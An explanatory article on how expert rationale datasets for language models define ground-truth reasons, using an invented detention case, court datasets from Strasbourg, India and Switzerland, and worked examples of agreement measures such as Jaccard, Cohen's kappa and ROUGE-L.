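# Whose reasoning counts as ground truth in expert rationale datasets

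## What is an expert rationale dataset, and whose reasons can it hold?

An expert rationale dataset is a collection of professional decisions, each with a recorded reason. The decisions may be court rulings, diagnoses or the conclusions of scientific papers. Developers train language models on these collections and use the recorded reasons to check whether a model that gives the right answer can also give a good reason for it. In an early example from 2007, Omar Zaidan, Jason Eisner and Christine Piatko used film reviews with marks on the words that justified calling each review positive or negative. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) lists 65 datasets with explanations of some kind. Crowdworkers, whom researchers hire online for small tasks, supplied most of those explanations. Experts contributed to only seven of the listed entries.

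Any reader can judge whether a film review is favourable, but particular people decide a court case, and someone else often writes the reason recorded in the dataset.

### An invented case

Suppose a man complains to a human rights court that his country held him for fourteen months before trial. The court's judgment sets out the facts in 25 numbered paragraphs, four of which matter here. A local court extended his detention five times in identical wording (paragraph 12). Prosecutors refused to show his lawyer the case file (paragraph 15). The local court took eleven weeks to answer a request for release (paragraph 19). He lost a fifth of his body weight in prison (paragraph 23).

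The judges hold, by four votes to three, that the state violated his right to liberty. A registrar, one of the lawyers on the court's staff, drafts the judgment and bases it on paragraphs 12 and 19. Registry lawyers at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg often draft judgments on instructions from the judge in charge of the case, according to the legal blog Strasbourg Observers (2015).

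Some years later, a research team adds the case to a dataset. The team removes the court's reasoning, keeps the facts, and pays an outside lawyer to mark the two paragraphs that best support the ruling. She marks 12 and 15. A law student who does the same task marks 19 and 23. The team then trains a language model to predict the outcome and mark two paragraphs. The model correctly predicts a violation and marks 12 and 15. The same output scores two out of two against the outside lawyer's choice, one against the registrar's text, and zero against the student's choice.

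The label is the answer the model should predict, here the outcome "violation". A rationale is the recorded reason for a decision or label. The rationales in this case are marked passages, which computer scientists also call highlights. A rationale can also be a free-text explanation in the annotator's own words, such as "the local court never asked whether he still needed to be in prison". Researchers score a model's explanation against the reference rationale, often called "gold". If the team had used a program to collect every fact paragraph the court cites in the judgment, the result would have been a "silver" rationale, which no annotator marked.

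Scoring is one of three uses that Wiegreffe and Marasović distinguish. Developers also use rationales as extra training data to try to improve a model's predictions, and they train models to produce similar explanations. For all three uses, someone has to choose whose rationales go into the dataset.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

The developers in the invented case now test how their model reached its prediction. The model assigns a violation a probability of 0.90 when given the full text. When they delete paragraphs 12 and 15, the ones it marked, the probability falls only to 0.88. When they restore those paragraphs and delete the country's name, it falls to 0.55. The model had mostly learned that this country tends to lose.

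Its explanation was therefore convincing and wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urge researchers to distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what produced the decision. Confusing the two can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the persuasive explanation beside it for the model's actual reasoning.

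They also argue against testing faithfulness by asking people or by comparing a model's explanation with human gold labels. People who need the explanation don't understand the model well enough to judge it, and gold labels reflect human beliefs about how the model should reason. Overlap with a reference rationale therefore measures plausibility, even when the annotator is an expert.

In the standard form of the deletion test, p(y | x) is the probability that a model assigns to its predicted label y given the full text x, and R is the set of marked passages.

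- Comprehensiveness is the drop p(y | x) − p(y | x without R). A large drop suggests that the model relied on the marked passages. In the invented case the drop is 0.02.
- Sufficiency compares p(y | x) with p(y | R), the probability when the model sees the marked passages alone. If little changes, those passages are enough for the prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg note that such tests assume each part of a text contributes to the prediction independently of the others, which may not be true. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because no one can observe a model's decision process directly and the available tests rest on different assumptions.

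An explanation can also do well on faithfulness tests without convincing an expert. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) extracted passages to explain the predictions of a model that predicts Strasbourg rulings. Their better method scored 0.78 on a normalised comprehensiveness scale, compared with 0.45 for randomly chosen passages. A legal expert then read the passages that this method had extracted from ten cases. In seven cases, the expert found that the passages neither supported a violation nor sufficed to establish one. Many were just dates, stray nouns or clauses without a subject. The review was small, with one reader and ten cases, but the gap between the method's score and the expert's judgement is wide.

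Judges' explanations can be unfaithful too. Legal theorists have long separated discovery, meaning how a judge actually reaches a decision, from justification, meaning how she defends it in public. Silveira (2014), in *Discovery and Justification of Judicial Decisions*, credits Richard Wasserstrom with giving the distinction its force in legal theory. Wasserstrom used it to explain the quarrel between the Legal Formalists, who had been studying justification, and the American Realists, who had been studying discovery. The reasons in a published judgment may be the ones that led the judge to her decision, or ones she found afterwards and thought good enough. Some theorists deny that discovery and justification can be cleanly separated. Bruce Anderson, whose work Silveira builds on, observed that a judge still has new insights while testing a tentative decision against the law. A judgment can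 therefore be partly faithful, but how far is hard to establish, because nobody can rerun the deliberation without one of the stated reasons to see whether the decision changes.

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) trace the idea of plausibility in AI explanation to the stories people tell after the event to justify what they did. They also show how imitating human rationales could hide a model's real grounds. For example, a model might wrongly call a film review negative because the word "Iran" is common in negative reviews. People rarely give a country's name as their reason, so a model trained on their rationales would mark the word "disappointed" instead.

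### Five things "ground truth" can mean

Dataset makers may mean any of five things when they call a rationale the ground truth. In the invented case, suppose that the presiding judge, whose vote broke the tie, would have voted the other way if the man had not lost weight.

1. **What caused the decision.** Paragraph 23 did, in the sense that without it the vote would have gone the other way. The other three judges in the majority were moved by paragraph 12.
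2. **What the decision-maker stated.** The judgment rests on paragraphs 12 and 19.
3. **What would justify the decision.** Paragraphs 12, 15 and 19 all count in favour of the ruling as a matter of law. Paragraph 23 does not, because it concerns prison conditions, which fall under a different right.
4. **Why the annotator would decide that way.** For the outside lawyer, this is 12 and 15. For the student, it is 19 and 23.
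5. **What a panel of peers accepts.** Three experienced lawyers, shown each pair of paragraphs, accept 12 with 15 and also 12 with 19. They reject the student's pair.

The panel rejected the only rationale containing the paragraph that decided the case. That was the right choice for collecting good legal reasons, but a mistake if the aim was to record why this court ruled as it did.

Philosophers draw a similar distinction for action in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates normative reasons, which favour an act, from motivating reasons, for which someone does it. Reducing child obesity is a good reason for a government to tax sugary drinks. But if the government does so because some ministers own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, that good reason is not, or not wholly, the government's reason. The entry adds a third kind, explanatory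 reasons. Othello's motivating reason for killing Desdemona is her infidelity, which never happened, while the explanatory reason is that he believed she was unfaithful. Similarly, a judge who misread eleven weeks as eleven months could honestly state her reason, and it would be false.

A court poses a difficulty that Othello does not, because it is several people. Judges can agree on a result for different reasons and then sign a text whose wording a registrar proposed. The stated reasons belong to the court as an institution and may not describe any one person's thinking. A treating clinician's note has one author, so it at least makes sense to ask whether the note matches what that author thought.

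### What people give when someone asks them to explain

Even a rationale from the right person may not contain reasoning. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, argues that the word "explanation" has become overloaded in the study of language and AI, and sorts what annotators supply into three kinds. A proximal mechanism conveys, at least in part, how the text leads to the label. Evidence is only the relevant part of the text. A procedure is a rule that someone could follow step by step. Marked passages are evidence, and Tan argues that evidence alone does not explain. The outside lawyer's mark on paragraph 12 shows where she looked but leaves out the legal step, which is that a court must give fresh reasons each time it prolongs detention.

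Tan then questions whether people can supply valid mechanisms at all. Predicting is easier than explaining. Most drivers know that the car will start when they turn the key, but few could say in detail why. Everyday explanations also leave out most of the steps, and people readily explain labels that are wrong. Psychologists have also found that people's reports of their own thinking can be highly inaccurate. A person who gives a correct label may therefore still give an incorrect rationale for it.

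It is less clear how far this applies to experts. Tan's examples come mostly from everyday language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, while lawyers and scientists train for years in giving reasons that colleagues will check. But that training mainly concerns justifying decisions, and it gives experts no obvious advantage in knowing what caused their own.

A decision can also have more than one good explanation. Wiegreffe and Marasović warn researchers not to assume that only one is correct, and recommend collecting several for each item. If a dataset stores only one, a model that gives a different good explanation loses points unfairly. In the invented case, a model that marked 15 and 19 would have two sound legal reasons but would score only one out of two against the lawyer's rationale.

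When annotators disagree, some of them may be wrong. In one collection of common-sense questions that Wiegreffe and Marasović reviewed, the sentence "rivers flow trough [sic] valleys" appears as the explanation for 529 different items, probably the work of one inattentive person. They therefore want dataset makers to check whether each explanation is plausible and to report the results alongside inter-annotator agreement, which measures how similar different people's annotations are. Low agreement among explanations that pass the check suggests real variety.

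### Why the annotator's position matters

Which of the five meanings a rationale has depends a good deal on whether the annotator knew the outcome, which documents she had, and what the researchers asked her. Three legal datasets made these choices differently. Two use Strasbourg cases. Namazov and colleagues built one, and Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021) released the other earlier, in *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*. Malik, Sanjay and colleagues (2021) presented the third, which covers the Supreme Court of India, in *ILDC for CJPE*.

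| Dataset | What the annotator knows of the outcome | What the annotator reads | What the annotator marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalkidis and colleagues | Nothing | The facts only | Paragraphs that "clearly" point to rights the applicant should have invoked |
| Malik and colleagues | Nothing; the annotator must predict it | The whole case, minus the closing part that states the decision | Sentences that explain the annotator's own predicted judgment |
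| Namazov and colleagues | The right at issue, and that the court found a violation | The facts only | Information that supports the violation |

An annotator who knows the outcome looks for support for it, so the expert who marked passages for Namazov and colleagues had no reason to mark a fact that favoured the state. An annotator who does not know the outcome may explain one that the court did not reach. Malik and colleagues gave 56 cases to five annotators, a law professor and his students, each of whom predicted the court's decision correctly in 89 to 98 per cent of cases. The least accurate annotator got six cases wrong, and the sentences marked in those six are reasons for the result the court rejected. They are a good record of why that annotator would have decided that way, but they do not explain the court's ruling.

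Telling the annotator the answer does not solve the problem. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that people who explain someone else's label may doubt that it is right, and that the explanation is then "at best a hypothesis and at worst a guess". They prefer to have one person supply both the label and the explanation. If that isn't possible, they suggest asking the annotator whether she agrees with the label. For a court ruling, only the second option is available unless the judges themselves agree to annotate.

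The documents shown to annotators determine how much of the court's own reasoning they can copy. Malik and colleagues cut only the end of each judgment, so their experts could mark sentences in which the judges were already arguing towards the result. Annotators who see only the facts have to reconstruct the argument. Malik and colleagues also removed the judges' names, because their legal experts advised that a judge's identity can strongly indicate how a case will end. This was a sensible guard against bias, but it also hid from the annotators something that may have helped cause the decisions.

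The question put to the expert also affects whose reasons a dataset holds. Chalkidis and colleagues asked a lawyer which rights the applicant should have invoked, so their gold rationales concern the applicant's decision about what to complain about. Their silver rationales are the paragraphs that the court cites in its ruling. Because the applicant and the court made different decisions, some mismatch between the two sets would not be an error. The lawyer sometimes picked rights that the applicant had left out. He attributed this to attorneys advising clients to drop complaints that the facts suggest but that they cannot prove.

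Small changes in the wording of the instructions also matter. Tan compares two instructions for explaining the sentiment of a review, one asking for the most important words and the other for all the words that reflect the sentiment. The outside lawyer in the invented case had to choose the two best paragraphs. If the team had asked for every paragraph that supports the ruling, she would have marked 12, 15 and 19, and the model would have found two of the three.

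## How is agreement between two rationales measured?

Two annotators who explain the same decision rarely mark exactly the same words, and researchers have no standard measure of how close two rationales are. Malik and colleagues compared their five annotators using eight measures, several of which other researchers had designed to score machine translations or summaries. The same pair of rationales can look similar on one measure and very different on another.

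### Measures of overlap

Suppose two outside lawyers, A and B, read a 100-word summary of a case and mark the words that support the ruling. A marks 30 words and B marks 20, with 10 in common. Let a and b be the numbers of words that A and B mark, s the number they both mark, and n the number of words in the text.

- Jaccard similarity = s / (a + b − s). The shared words are 10 of the 40 that at least one lawyer marked, which gives 0.25.
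- Overlap-Min = s / min(a, b), or 10/20 = 0.50.
- Overlap-Max = s / max(a, b), or 10/30 = 0.33.
- F1 = 2s / (a + b), or 20/50 = 0.40.

Overlap-Min, Overlap-Max, F1 and Jaccard can all be calculated from the same two fractions. In this example, A marked half of the words B marked, and B marked a third of the words A marked. Overlap-Min is always the larger fraction and Overlap-Max the smaller. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that leans towards the smaller, and here it is 0.40. Jaccard equals F1 / (2 − F1), so the same result is 0.25 on the Jaccard scale.

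None of the four takes account of the words that neither lawyer marked. Raw agreement does. The lawyers treated 70 of the 100 words alike (10 that both marked and 60 that both left alone), so raw agreement, P_o, is (n − a − b + 2s) / n = 0.70. Much of that could be luck. If A marked 30 per cent of the words at random and B marked 20 per cent, both would mark 6 per cent and both would skip 56 per cent. The agreement expected by chance, P_e, is therefore 0.62. Cohen's kappa is the fraction of the possible agreement beyond chance that the annotators achieved:

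κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e) = (0.70 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.21

In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio give an example in which two people sort 100 remarks into statements and requests for information, and agree on 70. Chance agreement is 54 per cent, so kappa is 0.35. Chance agreement rises as the categories become less balanced. When 95 per cent of items belong to one category, it is about 90.5 per cent, so two annotators who agree on 90 per cent of items have done worse than chance. Rationales are often close to this imbalanced, because annotators leave most of a long document unmarked.

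Kappa also depends on how much unmarked text surrounds the marks. If the lawyers' marks were in a 1,000-word judgment, raw agreement would be 0.97 and kappa 0.39, while the four overlap measures would not change. According to *f measure*, an entry in an online glossary, kappa approaches F1 as the number of possible segments grows. For a related reason, *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of wording in news articles that can trigger cognitive biases, uses F1 for marked words. When annotators may mark any stretch of text, there is no fixed set of unmarked items from which to calculate chance agreement.

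### When one annotator marks twice as much

If A marks 60 words instead of 30, the effect depends on how many of B's other ten words the 30 extra words include. They could include none or all ten, and would include about four if they fell at random.

| Measure | A marks 30, 10 shared | A marks 60, 10 shared (extra words miss) | A marks 60, 14 shared (random) | A marks 60, 20 shared (extra words cover B's) |
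|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Overlap-Min | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Overlap-Max | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| F1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Raw agreement | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.29 |

Overlap-Min never falls when the longer rationale grows. Adding random words raises it from 0.50 to 0.70 while every other score drops. If A marked the entire text, Overlap-Min would be 1.00 and kappa would be 0. A short rationale contained in a longer one therefore counts as complete agreement under Overlap-Min, even when the longer one includes 40 words that the other lawyer thought irrelevant.

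Overlap-Min can be high even when one rationale is much shorter than the other. The highest score Malik and colleagues found between two experts, 0.91, was an Overlap-Min between one who often gave the bare minimum of reasons and one who took a more holistic view. Overlap-Min is still useful for checking whether the shorter rationale contains anything the longer one leaves out, as long as another measure accompanies it.

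### Ranked paragraphs and ordered scores

A model that marks many paragraphs and one that marks few are hard to compare on F1, because the number of marks itself affects the score. Chalkidis and colleagues therefore preferred mean R-precision. For each case, the model ranks the paragraphs it has selected by confidence, and the scorer looks only at the top k, where k is the number of paragraphs in the reference rationale:

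R-precision = (reference paragraphs among the model's top k) / k

Mean R-precision is the average over all cases. The calculation works the same way with words. For example, B's 20 words can serve as the reference, with A treated as a model that ranks its 30 marked words by confidence. The score is 0.50 if all ten shared words are in A's top 20, and 0 if they are A's ten least confident choices. Adding 30 more words at the bottom of the ranking does not change either score.

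Unlike kappa, R-precision does not correct for chance. A random selection scores, on average, the fraction of the text that the reference covers, which is 0.20 here. When Chalkidis and colleagues selected paragraphs at random, the selection scored 0.35 against a lawyer who had marked 36 per cent of the paragraphs.

Some datasets ask experts for a score on an ordered scale. For Mehandru, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *ER-Reason*, emergency physicians rated how far each new finding changed the likelihood of a possible diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). Ordinary kappa treats +2 against +1 as just as bad as +2 against −2. Linearly weighted kappa makes the penalty grow with the distance:

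κ_w = 1 − (Σ w_ij O_ij) / (Σ w_ij E_ij), with w_ij = |i − j| / 4

O_ij is the number of items that one rater scored i and the other scored j, and E_ij is the number expected by chance.

Suppose A and B use this scale to rate how far four facts help the applicant. A gives +2, +1, 0 and −2, and B gives +1, +1, 0 and −2. The observed penalty averages 0.0625 per fact. Pairing each of A's scores with each of B's gives the average penalty expected by chance, 0.375, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.0625/0.375 = 0.83. If B had given the first fact −2, weighted kappa would be 0.43, but ordinary kappa would be 0.67 in both cases.

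Mehandru and colleagues used linear weights to keep the penalty proportional to the size of the error. Under these weights, the penalty for a one-step difference is a quarter of the penalty for a complete reversal. With squared distances, it would be a sixteenth.

### Words, sentences and paragraphs

The unit researchers count can matter more than the formula. Suppose the 100-word summary has two paragraphs, each with five sentences of ten words. A marks six words in each of the first five sentences, and B marks five words in each of four of those sentences. They still share ten words, so kappa on words is 0.21. If researchers instead count a sentence as marked when any word in it is marked, A has marked five sentences and B four of the same five, and kappa rises to 0.80. If they count paragraphs the same way, A and B have both marked the first and skipped the second, so they agree perfectly.

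Larger units can also lower a score. If the ten shared words fill one sentence, the rest of A's marks are in four other sentences, and the rest of B's are in the remaining five, Jaccard falls from 0.25 on words to 0.10 on sentences.

In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) had two experts in human rights law mark Strasbourg cases at the level of words, because paragraph-level scores "may over-estimate alignment" between models and experts. The researchers calculated kappa over every word in a case but counted stop words, such as "the" and "of", as unmarked even when an expert had marked them, which can raise kappa. In the worked example, if half of the words were stop words, spread evenly over marked and unmarked text, kappa would rise from 0.21 to 0.32 while F1 stayed at 0.40.

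Measured agreement also depends on how strictly the boundaries must match. In *MisSpans* (2026), a dataset of false passages in news stories, agreement between annotators was much higher under relaxed matching than when the passages they marked had to match exactly.

A single agreement figure therefore means little unless it is reported with the unit and the matching rule. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, warns that scores from different measures are not always comparable. Researchers often describe kappa with labels that Landis and Koch introduced in 1977, under which 0.21 counts as "fair". Not everyone accepts these thresholds, and F1 has no standard scale.

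### Explanations in the annotator's own words

Annotators write free-text explanations in their own words instead of marking words in a shared text, so researchers compare the wording. ROUGE-L, a measure from research on automatic summaries, finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It divides the length of that series by the length of each text and combines the two fractions as F1 does.

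In *ROUGE*, Lin compares "police killed the gunman" with "the gunman kill police". The longest sequence of words they share in the same order is "the gunman", two words out of four, so the score is 0.50 even though the second sentence reverses the killer and the victim.

ROUGE-L can also give a low score to two rationales that make nearly the same point. In the invented detention case, one lawyer might write "the local court never asked whether he still needed to be in prison" and another might write "judges kept renewing his detention without fresh reasons". The sentences have no words in common, so their ROUGE-L score is 0. Replacing "never" with "always" in the first sentence reverses its meaning, but the new sentence still scores 0.92 against the original.

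*MisSpans* compared explanations using a language model that scores how similar two sentences are in meaning, instead of matching words. Such a model can recognise synonyms, but it may still give a high score to two sentences that contradict each other.

### Agreeing on the decision, the passage and the reason

Annotators can agree on the decision and still mark different passages. Malik and colleagues measured agreement on decisions and passages separately, and found high agreement on decisions, with a kappa of 0.82 in a version for more than two annotators. For *BAIT*, annotators first said whether an article contained a particular trigger and then marked where it was. Of nine triggers, hindsight bias had the highest agreement on presence (kappa 0.63) and the lowest on location (F1 0.33). Annotators could apparently tell that an article showed hindsight bias without agreeing on which words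 showed it.

Two lawyers can also mark the same passage for different reasons. In the detention case, one lawyer marks paragraph 12, on the repeated extensions, because their identical wording suggests that the local court never reconsidered. Another marks it because five extensions show that a court kept the detention under review, which helps the state. Every overlap measure counts this as perfect agreement. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of marked text. Their experts reported that they might choose the same facts, interpret them differently and so predict different outcomes.

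Low overlap can also hide agreement. If a judgment mentions the missing reasons in two places, two lawyers with the same argument may each mark a different place. Only a free-text explanation or a conversation with the annotators would reveal that their arguments match.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement, and validity is its correctness against a chosen standard. Artstein (2012), in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, illustrates reliability with two thermometers. A mercury thermometer that varies by 0.1°C between readings is more reliable than an infrared one that varies by 0.4°C. But if the mercury thermometer's scale were printed two degrees too high, its readings would be consistent but incorrect.

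Agreement between annotators is evidence of reliability. Artstein and Poesio call reliability a prerequisite for validity, but point out that two observers of an event may share a prejudice and both be wrong. Two outside lawyers who learned the same doctrine from the same textbooks may well mark the same paragraphs, whether or not the judges relied on them. James adds that a homogeneous group of experts may agree closely while amplifying the biases its members share. Instructions can also produce agreement. If a research team told every annotator to mark only the opening paragraph, kappa would be 1.

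Studies of emotion can test annotators directly, because researchers can ask the writer of a text what they felt. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 social media users to label the emotions in their own posts. Other people and five language models from 2023 and 2024 then labelled the same posts. The models' labels generally agreed with one another more than the human annotators' labels did, and they matched the users' own labels somewhat better. But kappa between the users' labels and those of either group ranged only from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion.

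In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of customer-service conversations, outside annotators agreed well with each other on some labels, such as gratitude, with kappa above 0.64. Their average agreement with the participants' own reports was about 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure. The comparison is rough because the higher figure covers only the labels with relatively high agreement. The labels also describe emotions rather than reasons, and a judgment contains far more information about its grounds than a social media post does about its author's mood.

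Low agreement limits validity. One minus Jaccard behaves like a distance, so the distance between A's marks and B's can't exceed the sum of their distances from the court's. A and B are 0.75 apart in the worked example, so at least one of them must be 0.375 or more from the court's passages, which means a Jaccard of at most 0.625 with the court. High agreement doesn't guarantee validity, because two lawyers with identical marks could both have a Jaccard of 0 with the court.

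Whether agreement is good evidence depends on what the dataset makers mean by ground truth. If they want reasons that a panel of peers would accept, agreement among qualified outside lawyers is fairly direct evidence. If they want the court's stated reasons, they have to compare the lawyers' marks with the judgment.

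## Do lawyers explaining the same case choose the same reasons?

Lawyers who read the same case usually predict the same outcome, but they often mark different passages to explain it. How much they differ depends heavily on what researchers ask them to do. They agree closely when labeling the kind of argument a court is making or finding the facts that fit a named crime, but much less when deciding which facts matter to a human rights complaint.

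### Five readers of the Indian Supreme Court

The five annotators of ILDC, the Indian dataset that Malik and colleagues built, worked separately. Any two of them predicted the same outcome in 86 to 95 per cent of the 56 cases. They could also rank the sentences they marked. Rank 1 was for sentences that led immediately to the decision, rank 2 for sentences that contributed to it, rank 3 for signs that the Supreme Court disagreed with a lower court, and rank 4 or below for essential facts.

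Experts 1, 3 and 4 explained decisions holistically, marking both substantive points about which legal provisions applied and procedural ones, such as whether a lower court had jurisdiction. Experts 2 and 5 often marked only the minimum needed to reach the result and did not always cover both kinds of point. Experts 3 and 4 had the most similar rationales, as measured by ROUGE-L. The three holistic annotators still differed from one another, mostly over whether to include sentences that stated the facts.

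The Overlap-Min of 0.91 between Experts 2 and 4 suggests that some of this disagreement is about how much to mark. Telling the experts to mark either every ground for the decision or only the decisive one might have increased their agreement.

The annotators also had a lot of help from the judges. Each document left out only the closing statement of the decision, so the annotators were choosing among the court's sentences, including its arguments for the result. When the researchers gave prediction models a single extract from each case, the models did best with the last 512 tokens (words or fragments of words). Five lawyers who had only the facts would probably have agreed less on both outcomes and reasons.

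Some of the differences were plain mistakes. In a case from 1962, two annotators read that the Supreme Court had accepted an appeal and predicted that the appellant would win. The acceptance was an earlier ruling, which the court was defending as it rejected a request to review it. In an inheritance case from 1961, Expert 4 thought the appellant wanted an illegitimate son to inherit, when the appellant was contesting the son's claim. The wrong predictions in a case from 1954 are harder to call mistakes. Four of the five annotators predicted success for an appeal that the court dismissed, apparently because the court had accepted some of the appellant's arguments and rejected others. These examples concern outcomes, but an annotator who misunderstands what each side wants will also mark the wrong reasons.

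The benchmark that grew out of ILDC, Exploration Lab's *Court Judgment Prediction with Explanation (CJPE)*, stores the five experts' rationales separately and scores a model against each. The scores vary by expert. On ROUGE-1, which counts shared words in any order, the baseline model's explanations score 0.52 against Expert 2 and 0.39 against Expert 4. On ROUGE-L, which takes word order into account, they score highest against Expert 4 (0.44) and lowest against Experts 2 and 5 (both 0.41).

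### Two human rights experts and 76 complaints

Xu and colleagues set a harder task. Their dataset, RaVE, covers Strasbourg cases from 2019 to 2022. One of the two annotators had been a case lawyer at the court, and the other, a visiting law professor, had done a three-month traineeship there. They refined the instructions on ten pilot cases and then annotated 40 more. For each case, they received the facts and a list of the articles of the European Convention on Human Rights that the applicant said the state had violated. They predicted whether the court had found a violation of each article and marked the facts behind their prediction. Many applicants relied on several articles, so the 40 cases produced 76 case-article pairs.

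The mean kappa on words was 0.24, with a range from −0.03 to 0.56. Only 13 of the 76 pairs scored above 0.4. The average case had 2,764 words, of which the former court lawyer marked 485 and the professor 373. At those lengths, a kappa of 0.24 means that both experts marked about 150 of the same words, or roughly 40 per cent of the shorter rationale. The share is a little lower without stop words.

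The difference in how much the professor and the lawyer marked explains little of their disagreement, unlike in the Indian data. If the professor's marks had all fallen inside the lawyer's, kappa would have been about 0.85. In six pairs the lawyer found nothing relevant to mark, and in three of those the professor did find something.

With the experts' help, Xu and colleagues drew up a taxonomy of possible causes. Three lie in the material:

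- **Normative uncertainty.** The Convention's drafters kept its wording abstract so that courts could adapt it, and more than one legal argument can often justify a result.
- **Narrative unclarity.** The facts section is a registrar's summary. Registrars differ in style, and some repeat events or include a great deal of detail.
- **Missing context.** The annotators may not know enough about what the applicant was complaining of.

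The other causes lie in the annotators. They can be careless or struggle with the software, they have different training and opinions, and their views can change over time, as can the case law.

Xu and colleagues then looked for measurable proxies for some of these causes and compared mean kappa with and without each one. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the proxy made no difference.

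| Suspected cause | Stand-in | Mean kappa without it | Mean kappa with it | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normative uncertainty | The judges' vote was split | 0.218 | 0.344 | 0.002 |
| Normative uncertainty | The court listed the case as a "key case" | 0.242 | 0.249 | 0.856 |
| Missing context | The complaint is absent from the court's database entry | 0.278 | 0.086 | < 0.001 |
| Missing context | The complaint is under Article 6 | 0.260 | 0.150 | 0.020 |
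| Subjectivity | The experts predicted different outcomes | 0.225 | 0.341 | 0.038 |
| Subjectivity | The experts differed in whether they knew the case | 0.239 | 0.260 | 0.651 |

For narrative unclarity they used the number of paragraphs in the facts. Agreement fell as the number rose, with a correlation of −0.27.

The largest drop, to 0.086, may have occurred because the experts were not told which complaints were main and which were subsidiary. They said this affected how they read a case. The court's database tends to record an applicant's main complaint and leave out subsidiary ones, so a missing entry suggests a subsidiary complaint. The experts did see the missing complaints, because Xu and colleagues had rebuilt the list from the judgments after finding mismatches in about a quarter of the cases they sampled. Article 6, on the right to a fair trial, caused a similar problem. It contains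 many separate guarantees, and the experts did not know which ones the applicant had invoked, so one could mark facts about delay while the other marked facts about access to a lawyer.

These results support a weaker claim than Xu and colleagues' conclusion that disagreement came mainly from an underspecified legal context. Agreement was only 0.278 even on complaints that appeared in the database, so side complaints account for little of the overall disagreement. The averages suggest that each of the smaller groups behind the significant results contains only about 10 to 20 pairs, and pairs from the same case are not independent. Xu and colleagues also ran seven tests, and only the results for side complaints and split votes would remain significant after a standard correction for that number.

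The experts agreed more on cases that divided the judges. Xu and colleagues had expected them to agree less, on the assumption that legal uncertainty makes experts disagree. They suggest that the law may have settled since the rulings, which is possible, but the oldest case was only about four years old when the study came out. A close case may also depend on a few conspicuous facts, which both experts would mark however they interpreted them.

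The figures for different predictions support the same conclusion, although Xu and colleagues describe the variable's coding inconsistently. They define the value 1 in one passage as meaning that the experts made the same prediction, but the variable's name, "DiffPred", and their discussion of the result imply that 1 means different predictions. The second meaning is almost certainly right. The averages suggest that only about a dozen of the 76 pairs had the value 1, and if those were the pairs with matching predictions, two specialists would have contradicted each other on roughly four-fifths of the complaints, which seems unlikely. So the experts' marks overlapped more when they disagreed about the outcome, which fits their own report that they could pick the same facts and interpret them differently.

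The instructions also allowed differences unrelated to legal reasoning. Experts were to mark one mention of a repeated event if it merely showed a regular pattern, but every mention if the repetition was itself legally decisive. Suppose the judgment in the invented detention case had described each of the five extensions in a separate paragraph. One expert could have marked a single paragraph and another all five, even if both had the same argument.

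Xu and colleagues also compared the experts with six prediction models built on versions of BERT, a language model from 2018. The models' average kappa was 0.11 to 0.12 with the lawyer and 0.09 to 0.10 with the professor. Models that also received the text of the relevant article predicted outcomes better, but their explanations were hardly any closer to the experts'. These scores are low, but the two experts' average kappa with each other was only 0.24.

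### Facts for and against a Swiss ruling

Annotators for a Swiss dataset had far more context. *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction* (Santosh, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024) presents rationales for 108 Federal Supreme Court cases, divided equally between German, French and Italian. A lawyer and two master's students in law read each judgment in full, including the court's reasoning and ruling, and consulted legislation or earlier cases when necessary. They then marked which parts of the facts supported the ruling and which opposed it, and everything else counted as neutral. They could mark part of a sentence, because one sentence can contain a fact for each side.

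The researchers showed annotators the whole judgment partly so that they would agree more often. Whether a fact supports or opposes a ruling can depend on how the court interpreted it, and without the whole judgment, an annotator who already knew the case would have had an advantage over the others.

All three annotated only the German cases. In the first round, Jaccard similarity between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.64 to 0.82, and ROUGE-L from 0.68 to 0.87. These scores look much better than those for RaVE, but they include the names of lower courts, which the annotators also had to mark and which are easy to agree on. The Jaccard score is also higher than Overlap-Max for every pair, which is impossible if both measures cover the same words.

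The annotators agreed notably less on facts that opposed the ruling. They found these facts hard to identify, and settling their disagreements took considerable effort. The court's reasoning may have helped less here, since judges justifying a ruling have little reason to list everything that counts against it. The annotators eventually settled on one annotated version of each case, but Santosh and colleagues acknowledge that a single ground truth may hide genuine differences between lawyers.

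They used this version to test six kinds of prediction model, deleting one to four sentences with the same label at a time. A model's confidence should fall when supporting facts are deleted and rise when opposing facts are. F1 scores for supporting facts were 0.15 to 0.27 in German, 0.40 to 0.49 in French and 0.11 to 0.20 in Italian. For opposing facts, every score was below 0.04.

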